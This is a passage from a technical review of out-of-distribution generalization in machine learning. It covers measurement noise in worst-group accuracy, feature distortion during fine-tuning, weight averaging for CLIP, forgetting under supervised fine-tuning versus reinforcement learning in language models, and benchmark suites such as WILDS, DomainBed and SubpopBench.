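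Early training can also affect final OOD accuracy. Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained only the last layers of a network at first and added the earlier layers step by step. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10 images, the best schedule raised accuracy by 3.25 points over standard training. Waiting too long to add layers sharply lowered ID accuracy. The study compares finished networks, so it does not show accuracy falling within a run.

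### Noise and the size of the falls

Accuracy on a small group is hard to measure precisely. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so if the true accuracy is 66%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The smallest group in the CivilComments test set has 6,455 comments, and the corresponding standard error is about 0.6 points. On CivilComments, the larger uncertainty comes from variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 6.2 points without class balancing.

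Comparing two checkpoints on the same images removes some of the noise, because only images whose classification changes affect the difference. Suppose the later checkpoint misclassifies 30 images of blond men that the earlier one got right, and correctly classifies 12 that the earlier one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 10 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. A single run can therefore reveal a collapse on CelebA, but not a fall of two or three points.

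Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. If four groups have the same true accuracy and each measurement has an independent standard error of 3 points, the lowest measurement will be about 3 points too low on average. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that the expected minimum drops as the number of groups grows, especially when the groups are small, and suggests averaging over several of the worst groups. The worst group can also change between checkpoints, so a separate curve for each group is more informative.

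Picking the best epoch introduces the opposite error by overstating accuracy. If a network's true accuracy stays constant over ten checkpoints and each measurement has an independent error of 1 point, the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.5 points too high, and accuracy will seem to have declined by the last checkpoint. This affects the plots in which Teney and colleagues mark the epochs of highest ID and highest OOD performance in each run, since noise alone would produce some gap between the two. Noise does not explain a trend that recurs across seeds, such as the one on Camelyon17. Researchers could avoid the bias by choosing the epoch on one half of the OOD data and measuring accuracy on the other half. Averaging a network's parameters over part of the run also makes the result less dependent on any single checkpoint.

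Comparisons with early-stopped networks give a rough estimate of how far worst-group accuracy falls during class-balanced training. LaBonte and colleagues list worst-group accuracies from earlier work that used class balancing with early stopping, next to their own results without early stopping. On CivilComments, accuracy was 78.9% with early stopping and 61.4% without it, a difference of 17.5 points that far exceeds the variation between runs. On CelebA, the figures were 76.8% and 67.2%, but standard deviations of 7.7 and 5.6 points make that difference uncertain. The networks also differed in tuning and training data, so neither difference measures how far accuracy falls within a single run.

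Without class balancing, ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA could fall substantially during training, but this has not been shown. Tuned ERM reached only 47.8% in the 2019 experiments. Idrissi and colleagues later searched over learning rates and batch sizes as well, and reached 79.7% with the same kind of network. Much of that gain may come from the settings, and only the tuned network's accuracy curve could show how much it would lose with longer training.

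Accuracy that falls during training can also recover later. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) reviews experiments in which this happened to groups of atypical examples, as it does to the minority in some of the two-layer models. If a run ended near the low point, the drop would look permanent. LaBonte and colleagues trained until the loss was close to zero, so little remained to drive further learning, and a later recovery is less likely in their networks.

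## Fine-tuning of pretrained vision and language models

A pretrained model has learned useful features from a large, varied dataset. Fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower dataset and can damage those features, a risk that doesn't arise when a network starts from random parameters. Researchers have found declines in accuracy during fine-tuning, first in image classifiers and then in language models. Some of these declines look like overfitting to the new data, and others like forgetting of earlier abilities.

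### Robustness that fades while accuracy rises

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned pretrained image networks on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. After every epoch they measured effective robustness, the amount by which OOD accuracy exceeds what ID accuracy would predict:

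$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

The curve β comes from a fit to many ordinary finished models. For CIFAR-10 and its newer replica CIFAR-10.1, the fit is

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(a) = 0.8318\,\operatorname{logit}(a) - 0.4736, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Effective robustness rose during fine-tuning and then gradually disappeared on both CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, a replica of the ImageNet test set. Some of it remained on two more distant test sets. Networks trained from random parameters had no significant effective robustness at any point.

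ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising as the effective robustness faded. For example, a hypothetical network might have 90% ID accuracy and 83% OOD accuracy midway through fine-tuning. If the curve predicts 79.5% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, the network's effective robustness is 3.5 points. If it finishes with 97% ID accuracy and 91.8% OOD accuracy, exactly as the curve predicts, it has lost all its effective robustness even though its OOD accuracy has risen by almost 9 points.

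### Feature distortion

Linear probing protects pretrained features by training only the network's last layer, called the head, and leaving the other layers unchanged. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared it with full fine-tuning, which updates every layer. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six in-distribution (ID) and ten out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets.

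| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Kumar and colleagues explain the difference with a two-layer linear network. A matrix *B* turns the input *x* into features, and the head *v* turns the features into a prediction, *v*<sup>⊤</sup>*Bx*. If the rows of *X* are the training inputs and *Y* holds the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the features is

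$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The argument then has four steps.

1. A new head starts at random values or zero, so the first predictions are wrong and the error *XB*<sup>⊤</sup>*v* − *Y* is large.
2. Gradient descent reduces the error by changing *B* and *v* at the same time.
3. The gradient for *B* ends with a multiplication by *X*. If a direction *u* is perpendicular to every training input, then *Xu* = 0, and the features *Bu* never change. Only the features along the training directions do.
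4. The same head serves all inputs. Training adjusts it to the changed features, so it no longer suits the unchanged ones.

A small example shows how full fine-tuning can cause errors outside the training domain. Suppose the correct output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and pretraining has found this feature, but *x*₂ is zero in all the training data. Linear probing learns a head of 1, which is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning computes *v*(*bx*₁ + *x*₂), with *b* starting at 1 and *v* at 0. With very small steps, *b*² − *v*² stays equal to 1, and training stops when *vb* = 1, which gives *b* ≈ 1.27 and *v* ≈ 0.79. The network is then correct on all the training data, but for an input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 it predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

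With a starting head of 1, the error would be zero and nothing would change. This is why linear probing before full fine-tuning helps.

In the example, the error on the new input falls from 1 to 0.21 during fine-tuning and never rises. Feature distortion can therefore explain why full fine-tuning ends up worse than linear probing even if OOD accuracy never falls during the run. The main theorem likewise gives a lower bound on the OOD error at every point in training.

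Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction by using OOD test accuracy to choose the stopping time and learning rate. Full fine-tuning's average OOD accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.3%, while linear probing reached 67.1%. Stopping too late therefore lowered full fine-tuning's average accuracy by at most about 2 points.

Direct measurements of the features only partly support the theory. On animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but the difference was small, whereas in the linear model the features of perpendicular inputs do not move at all. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances by a factor of more than 15.

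The theory also requires good pretrained features and a large shift. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the training data. On DomainNet, where the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, linear probing was 24 points more accurate. It was also more accurate on DomainNet's ID data, so part of that gap is not due to the shift. Excluding DomainNet reduces the average OOD gap from 6.9 points to 5.0.

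Other experiments reversed the ranking. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), which compares seven fine-tuning strategies on six training domains, linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). Apart from linear probing, the strategies differed little. Freezing the pretrained features helps when they already suit the new domain, but it is not generally safer.

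### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Some pretrained models can do a task before any fine-tuning, which makes it possible to measure what they lose. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, can classify ImageNet photographs by comparing them to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned all its layers on ImageNet and then averaged the parameters of the original model, θ₀, and the fine-tuned one, θ₁:

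$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The table gives accuracy in percent, with α = 0.5 for the average.

| Test set | Original | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 (replica) | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
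| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Between the start and end of fine-tuning, accuracy fell on four of the five shifted test sets, while in-distribution accuracy rose by almost 10 points. The exception was the shifted test set most like ImageNet.

Fine-tuning started from the classifier that CLIP builds from captions, so a randomly initialized head cannot have caused this fall in accuracy. But that classifier was wrong on 23% of ImageNet, which left much of the error that drives changes to the features, and more than a head trained by linear probing would have left.

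After 10 epochs, two networks whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet, the in-distribution set, but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. An engineer who tuned the learning rate on ImageNet could easily pick the one that gives lower accuracy on the shifted sets.

Averaging the original and fine-tuned models gave higher accuracy than either model alone on all six test sets. This gain is only weak evidence that fine-tuning caused forgetting, because averaging also helped where the original model had little accuracy to restore. On satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, the original model scored below 30%, yet averaging raised OOD accuracy by 3.5 and 6.2 points over the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models make different mistakes and that each tends to be more confident on the data where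 it is more accurate, which could also explain the gain.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune language models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word, by minimizing

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

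*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks where a rule changes between training and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. The prompt always states the current rule. With the cards 1, 3, 6 and a king, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 under the test rule. In a second task, the model follows directions through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

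Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal computation for each. The table gives out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in percent.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
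| GeneralPoints, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

They concluded that SFT tends to memorize the training data, while RL learns rules that generalize. They also found that RL failed without a first round of SFT, because the original model did not follow the required answer format. After excessive SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, and RL failed to restore OOD accuracy.

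### An early peak in the card game

The comparison by Chu and colleagues does not show how well the model performed earlier in SFT. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested many checkpoints of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B. OOD accuracy on GeneralPoints peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen. It then declined while ID test loss kept falling and ID accuracy kept rising, so ordinary early stopping could not detect the decline.

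*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies in percent.

| Model | Peak during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

RL recovered most of the lost accuracy but did not exceed the earlier peak. Jin and colleagues therefore propose replacing "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" with "SFT forgets, RL recovers".

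The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Qwen. Of the test's 234 hands of cards, Llama got 20 fewer right at the end of SFT than at its peak, while Qwen got only 6 fewer. Qwen's drop of 2.6 points could be noise, because the standard error of a single measurement is about 2.5 points and choosing the best of many checkpoints overstates the peak.

Part of the early rise in Llama's OOD accuracy may reflect better formatting. At checkpoint 10, 80% of its answers to OOD hands had an invalid format, and it solved none of the hands. By checkpoint 50, format errors had almost vanished and accuracy was 12.4%, so most of the rise came while the model was learning how to present an answer. Jin and colleagues attribute the remaining 5 points, gained by checkpoint 140, to better arithmetic.

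OOD loss was lowest at checkpoint 30 and had nearly doubled by checkpoint 140, while accuracy was still improving, much as in the CIFAR-10 networks of Şimşek and colleagues. Jin and colleagues think this happened because the model increasingly treated face cards as 10, which raised the loss, but also became more likely to find a valid equation when it read them correctly.

### The range from which RL can recover

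Jin and colleagues started reinforcement learning (RL) from many supervised fine-tuning checkpoints of Llama. RL restored out-of-distribution accuracy only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where in-distribution accuracy was roughly 40% to 80%. They attribute this to RL needing a mixture of successes and failures to learn from.

GRPO, an RL algorithm, compares several answers to the same question, so it gets no signal when they all succeed or all fail. With four independent answers per question, 84% of groups contain both successes and failures when the model succeeds 60% of the time, but only 19% do when it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time.

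A sweep of Qwen checkpoints with GRPO also found a bounded range. The table gives selected results in percent.

| SFT checkpoint | ID before RL | OOD before RL | OOD after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09 | 19.67 | 16.67 |
| 400 | 32.48 | 15.38 | 16.67 |
| 800 | 46.58 | 14.10 | 19.67 |
| 1,100 | 57.26 | 13.68 | 16.24 |
| 1,300 | 60.70 | 17.95 | 8.55 |
| 1,600 | 67.52 | 12.82 | 9.83 |

RL raised OOD accuracy when started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when started from any of the eight outside that range. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be noise. But the success rate does not explain the upper limit well, because RL lowered OOD accuracy from checkpoint 1,300, where ID accuracy was 61%, well inside the range that worked for Llama. The OOD accuracy of the SFT checkpoints also did not fall steadily, and was almost as high at 1,300 as early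 on.

Jin and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's weight matrices. They wrote each matrix as *U*Σ*V*<sup>⊤</sup>, where Σ contains the singular values and *U* and *V* contain the singular vectors. Restoring the singular values from an earlier checkpoint hardly affected accuracy. Restoring the singular vectors changed it considerably, and in Llama it recovered some OOD accuracy. This shows where the weights changed but doesn't explain the change, because the singular values had barely moved during fine-tuning and so the singular vectors had to account for nearly everything the model learned or lost.

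### Declines on public benchmarks

GeneralPoints is artificial, so Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen models on public data, first with SFT on Open-R1, a collection of worked reasoning examples, and then with RL on mathematics problems. The ID average covers six mathematics benchmarks, where a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is right. The OOD average covers six benchmarks on science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness, with one attempt per problem.

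| Model | Average | Original | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ID | 59.68 | 62.47 | 62.87 |
| | OOD | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | ID | 48.45 | 51.04 | 50.82 |
| | OOD | 46.36 | 41.98 | 43.57 |

Jin and colleagues label the first column as the checkpoint with the highest OOD accuracy, and its scores match those they list elsewhere for the model before fine-tuning. On public benchmarks, therefore, OOD accuracy was highest before fine-tuning began, whereas in the card game it rose and then fell.

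The average score recovered almost completely, but this recovery combines new gains in some areas with lasting losses in others. The 7B model's score for following instructions fell from 61.37 to 52.13, and RL raised it only to 52.31. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 67.14 to 65.71, but RL then raised it to 71.43, above the original.

For the 3B model, Jin and colleagues report four of the OOD benchmarks at several SFT checkpoints. Their averages are as follows.

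| SFT checkpoint | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 58.2 | – |
| 200 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| 600 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| 1,400 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| 1,800 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| 2,400 | 48.5 | 46.5 |

This is the paper's clearest decline over a run. Half of it occurred in the first 200 checkpoints, so stopping SFT a little earlier would have prevented only part of the loss in accuracy. RL helped noticeably only in the middle of the range.

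RL can also severely degrade a model. When Jin and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the original 7B model for 400 steps, its safety score fell from 74.50 to 6.50, and its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 33.93 to 15.18. Its mathematics scores rose slightly.

### Replications and contrary results from 2026

Later work also finds a general difference between SFT and RL, but one that depends on the model and the training recipe. *OPDArena* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods on five base models trained for mathematics. RL kept OOD accuracy close to the base model's, while SFT generally reduced it more. The smallest models forgot less but also gained less from SFT, so these results give no reason to expect larger models to avoid forgetting.

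The same work tests whether RL retains more because the model learns from its own answers. In one method, a student model learns from answers it writes itself, with corrections guided by a teacher model. The student's OOD accuracy stayed close to the base model's when the teacher was trained with RL, but generally fell further when the teacher was trained with SFT. Learning from its own answers therefore did not by itself prevent the loss.

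*WinDOM* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a different task, finding the right place to click on a screen. Over 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's in-distribution accuracy rose from 70.0% to 82.1%, while its out-of-distribution accuracy fell. Starting reinforcement learning after 100 steps of preliminary training, rather than 900, led to higher out-of-distribution accuracy but 3 to 4 points lower in-distribution accuracy.

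This result differs from the card game, where RL did not help early checkpoints. The screen model was already right 70% of the time before any fine-tuning, so RL had successes to learn from immediately. The best starting point for RL probably depends on the model's skill rather than the number of SFT steps.

*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) reports a contrary result for a vision-language model trained on geometry problems and tested on MathVista, a broader set of mathematical questions with pictures. With the same basic recipe, the OOD score was 11.6 points higher after 100 steps of SFT than after 200, and the shorter run did not fall below the original model's 68.6. The loss came from training for too long rather than from SFT itself. The runs were not repeated with different seeds, but 11.6 points is a large difference.

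The model matters as well. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows up the work on singular vectors and finds that SFT can improve OOD performance in Llama-3.1-8B, while two Qwen models tend to forget. It relates this to the gradients. For a small step with learning rate η on the training data, the change in OOD loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{OOD}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\mathrm{ID}} \cdot \nabla L_{\mathrm{OOD}}$$

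If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on one distribution also helps on the other. The gradients were mostly aligned in Llama. In the Qwen models, the alignment was weaker and varied in sign, so smaller effects that this approximation leaves out could raise the OOD loss.

A model can lose abilities during RL, even on the kind of problem it trains on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test problems during GRPO and finds that models lose some solutions they had before. Replaying successful earlier attempts preserved more of them. Whether RL recovers lost abilities therefore depends on the starting point.

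### Training on spurious cases

If fine-tuning on ordinary data can strengthen spurious features, fine-tuning on data where those features mislead might weaken them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They collected questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered wrongly because of a misleading cue, such as an umbrella in a picture of a sunny day. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, covers 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with one real image and ten synthetic ones.

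They fine-tuned two models on some kinds of correlation and tested them on others. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen real spurious cases | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen real spurious cases | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.60 | 73.44 | 35.20 | 81.20 |
| Real spurious cases | 59.20 | 66.48 | 45.60 | 81.36 |
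| Synthetic spurious cases | 80.00 | 56.80 | 78.40 | 67.20 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.80 | 71.20 | 34.40 | 79.84 |
| Synthetic spurious and ordinary | 71.20 | 64.72 | 64.80 | 74.48 |

Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of spurious correlations roughly doubled accuracy on kinds of correlation absent from training, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions lowered it by only 1 to 2 points, so the size of the drop depended on the content of the data. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the models' earlier accuracy on ordinary questions came from shortcuts.

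The models may instead have overfitted to the new data, where the most obvious answer is wrong in every spurious case. A model could do well on these cases by learning to avoid obvious answers. That rule would also work on unseen spurious cases but fail on ordinary questions, which matches the results. The experiment cannot distinguish this rule from better attention to the whole image. Test questions in which the misleading cue happens to point to the correct answer would help tell them apart.

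### Forgetting or overfitting to the training domain

Jin and colleagues use "overfitting" only in its classical sense and say that their models do not overfit, because ID test loss keeps falling. This rules out the first row of the opening table but leaves two explanations for lower OOD accuracy. The model may have fitted peculiarities of the training domain, such as the rule that a king counts as 10, or it may have forgotten abilities that the new training did not exercise.

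The card game fits the first explanation better. ID accuracy rose throughout SFT, so the model could still combine numbers up to 10 into an equation. It must have become worse at reading J, Q and K as 11, 12 and 13, or at calculating with those values. Misreading the cards seems more likely, because in the failures that Chu and colleagues saw after excessive SFT, the model kept using the training rule.

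Researchers could settle this by writing the cards as the numerals 11, 12 and 13 instead of the letters J, Q and K, and tracking accuracy on both versions during SFT. If accuracy fell only with the letters, the model would have fitted the training rule. If it fell equally on both versions, the model would have lost some arithmetic ability. Jin and colleagues already separate wrong card values from failed equations, but they report these errors only up to checkpoint 150, before most of the decline.

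On the public benchmarks, forgetting is the more natural explanation, because the models fell below their original scores on tasks such as following instructions, which have no obvious connection to any peculiarity of the training problems. But SFT may have made some abilities harder to use without erasing them, since RL on mathematics restored much of the 7B model's truthfulness score without training on that benchmark.

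Fitting a peculiarity of the training data can also cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes a simple linear model in which several outputs have the same meaning. If the example answers consistently favor one of these outputs, SFT fits that preference along with the meaning. This can shift the boundary between meanings and undo earlier correct predictions, even when every example is correct. RL that rewards only the meaning treats equivalent outputs alike and, in the idealized case, avoids the problem. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference between RL and SFT to the data, and filters the SFT examples to narrow it.

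Replay, which mixes old training data into the new, is a more general test of whether forgetting causes the OOD decline. If it does, replay should reduce the decline. If the cause is instead a peculiarity of the new domain that the old data does not contradict, replay should protect accuracy on the old task but not OOD accuracy on the new one. Andreassen and colleagues ran this test by fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without replay and only to 63% with it, but replay did not help the network retain more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1.

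That result is evidence against forgetting as the cause of the lost robustness, at least forgetting as measured by ImageNet accuracy. In SpuriVerse, adding ordinary questions recovered about half of the accuracy lost on such questions but lost some of the gain on spurious cases. To distinguish forgetting from overfitting in the language models of Jin and colleagues, an experiment would need to repeat SFT with and without some general training data, then test the models on both the changed card rule and the unrelated benchmarks. The general data should help on both tests if forgetting is the cause, but only on the benchmarks if the models overfit to the card rule.

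## Benchmark suites for rare groups and unseen domains

A benchmark suite is a collection of datasets with fixed training and test data for comparing training methods. Suites cover far more kinds of data than the experiments on Waterbirds or the card game, but their results mostly give the accuracy of one chosen checkpoint per run, so they rarely show whether accuracy fell during training. Their most direct evidence about overfitting comes from comparisons of rules for choosing the checkpoint and the training settings.

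### Gaps on real data in WILDS

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its distribution shift caused a large drop in accuracy. They left out shifts that reduced the accuracy of standard models only slightly, such as several in Amazon and Yelp reviews. The suite therefore cannot be used to estimate how common large drops are.

The table gives ERM results, in percent, for four of the ten datasets. In iWildCam, the network identifies animal species in photographs from automatic cameras. In FMoW, it classifies land use in satellite images. It is trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward.

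| Dataset | Shift | Measure | ID | OOD or worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| CivilComments | Rare groups | Average, then worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |

Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Average accuracy on iWildCam fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that performance dropped mainly on rarer species. Koh and colleagues think the network probably overfits to particular species appearing in particular places. But both measures also depend on which animals pass a camera. Compared with the test cameras, the validation cameras, which were also absent from training, had a higher macro F1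 (37.4) and a lower average accuracy (62.7%).

On CivilComments, much of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy arose because toxic comments were rare overall. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. Group DRO, which also used information about mentions of Black identity, reached only 70.0%.

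### Separating the shift from harder test data

To check whether images from the test hospital were simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten tissue slides into the Camelyon17 training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. With ten runs per training set, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so most of the gain is unlikely to be noise.

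The same control shrank the gap on FMoW. The standard network's worst-region accuracy was 58.3% on images from the training period and 32.3% on later ones, a difference of 26 points. When half of the training images came from the later period, worst-region accuracy on the later images rose to 48.6%. The shift accounts for at least 16 points, and the other 10 may reflect harder images. The control can understate the effect of the shift, because the network has to fit both periods with the same amount of data.

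Detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields is much harder in some domains than in others. In one set of American photographs, accuracy was 34.7% even when training included photographs from the same set, and 16.0% when it did not. In another American set, the figures were 73.3% and 48.9%.

Missing information can also produce a gap. Koh and colleagues considered a dataset for predicting where regulatory proteins bind to DNA in new cell types, but left it out of WILDS. Even with training data from every cell type, they could not train one model that worked on all of them, and they suspected that the inputs or the type of model were inadequate.

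Differences in the labels are harder to rule out. On FMoW images from the training period, accuracy in Africa was 69.1%, second only to Oceania. On later images it fell to 32.3%, while every other region stayed above 55%. Oceania also has few training images, so a shortage of them alone does not explain Africa's drop. Koh and colleagues point out that African images contain many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere, but a constant difference would not explain the high accuracy on earlier African images, so something must also have changed over time.

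On CivilComments, annotators may disagree more about comments that mention some identities, which would limit the accuracy any model could reach on them. The groups are too small to test this by training a separate model on each. Comments mentioning Black identity, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

Training data from the test domain would help a network that had learned a misleading feature, but it would also help one that merely lacked examples of the new domain. So even when such data closes an accuracy gap, overfitting to the original domains may not be the cause.

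### DomainBed and the strength of plain ERM

By 2020, researchers had published many algorithms for unseen domains, usually with different networks and tuning procedures. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed to compare these algorithms under equal conditions. DomainBed has seven image datasets, each with several domains. For example, PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different cameras. Each experiment trains a network on all but one of a dataset's domains and tests it on the remaining one.

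Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM and eight specialized algorithms, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings using validation data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best alternative, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the network's features across domains, averaged 67.2%. No algorithm beat ERM by more than about a percentage point under any of the three selection rules they tried.

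ERM also outperformed the best results in earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger pretrained network, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. These are standard ways to raise ID accuracy, and here they raised OOD accuracy as well. This is evidence against the idea that fitting the training domains better generally lowers accuracy on unseen ones, although OOD accuracy could still fall late in a particular training run.

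### Two kinds of shift in OoD-Bench

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, offer a reason why specialized algorithms rarely beat ERM overall. They distinguish diversity shift, where the test data have feature values that never occur in training, from correlation shift, where familiar features have a different relation to the labels. Let *p* and *q* be the training and test distributions, and *z* the features that do not determine the label. *S* contains the values of *z* that occur in only one of the distributions, and *T* the values that occur in both. The two shifts are then

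$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Suppose a dataset has two labels, and half of its images are red and half green in both training and testing. Red images have the first label 90% of the time in training but 10% in testing, and these rates are reversed for green images. The diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8. If every test image were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

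The true features *z* of a photograph are unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimated the shifts by training a network to tell whether an example came from the training or the test data, then comparing the distributions of the features it had learned. Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 had mostly diversity shift, while a modified version of CelebA had mostly correlation shift. Most algorithms beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds. On four datasets with diversity shift, only one of 15 other algorithms had a higher average accuracy than ERM (71.1% against 70.5%).

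Waterbirds is an example of correlation shift, whereas under diversity shift a network may do badly simply because the inputs are unfamiliar. The drop in accuracy also depends on more than the dataset, since ERM reached 94.7% on Camelyon17 in OoD-Bench but 70.3% in WILDS. Researchers still use the distinction. For example, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not.

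### Rare groups in SubpopBench

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Change is Hard*, 2023) created SubpopBench to compare methods for rare groups. They tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best combination with three seeds.

Their analysis divides an input into core features *x*<sub>core</sub> and other attributes *a*, and splits the probability of label *y* into three factors:

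$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\mathrm{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\mathrm{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

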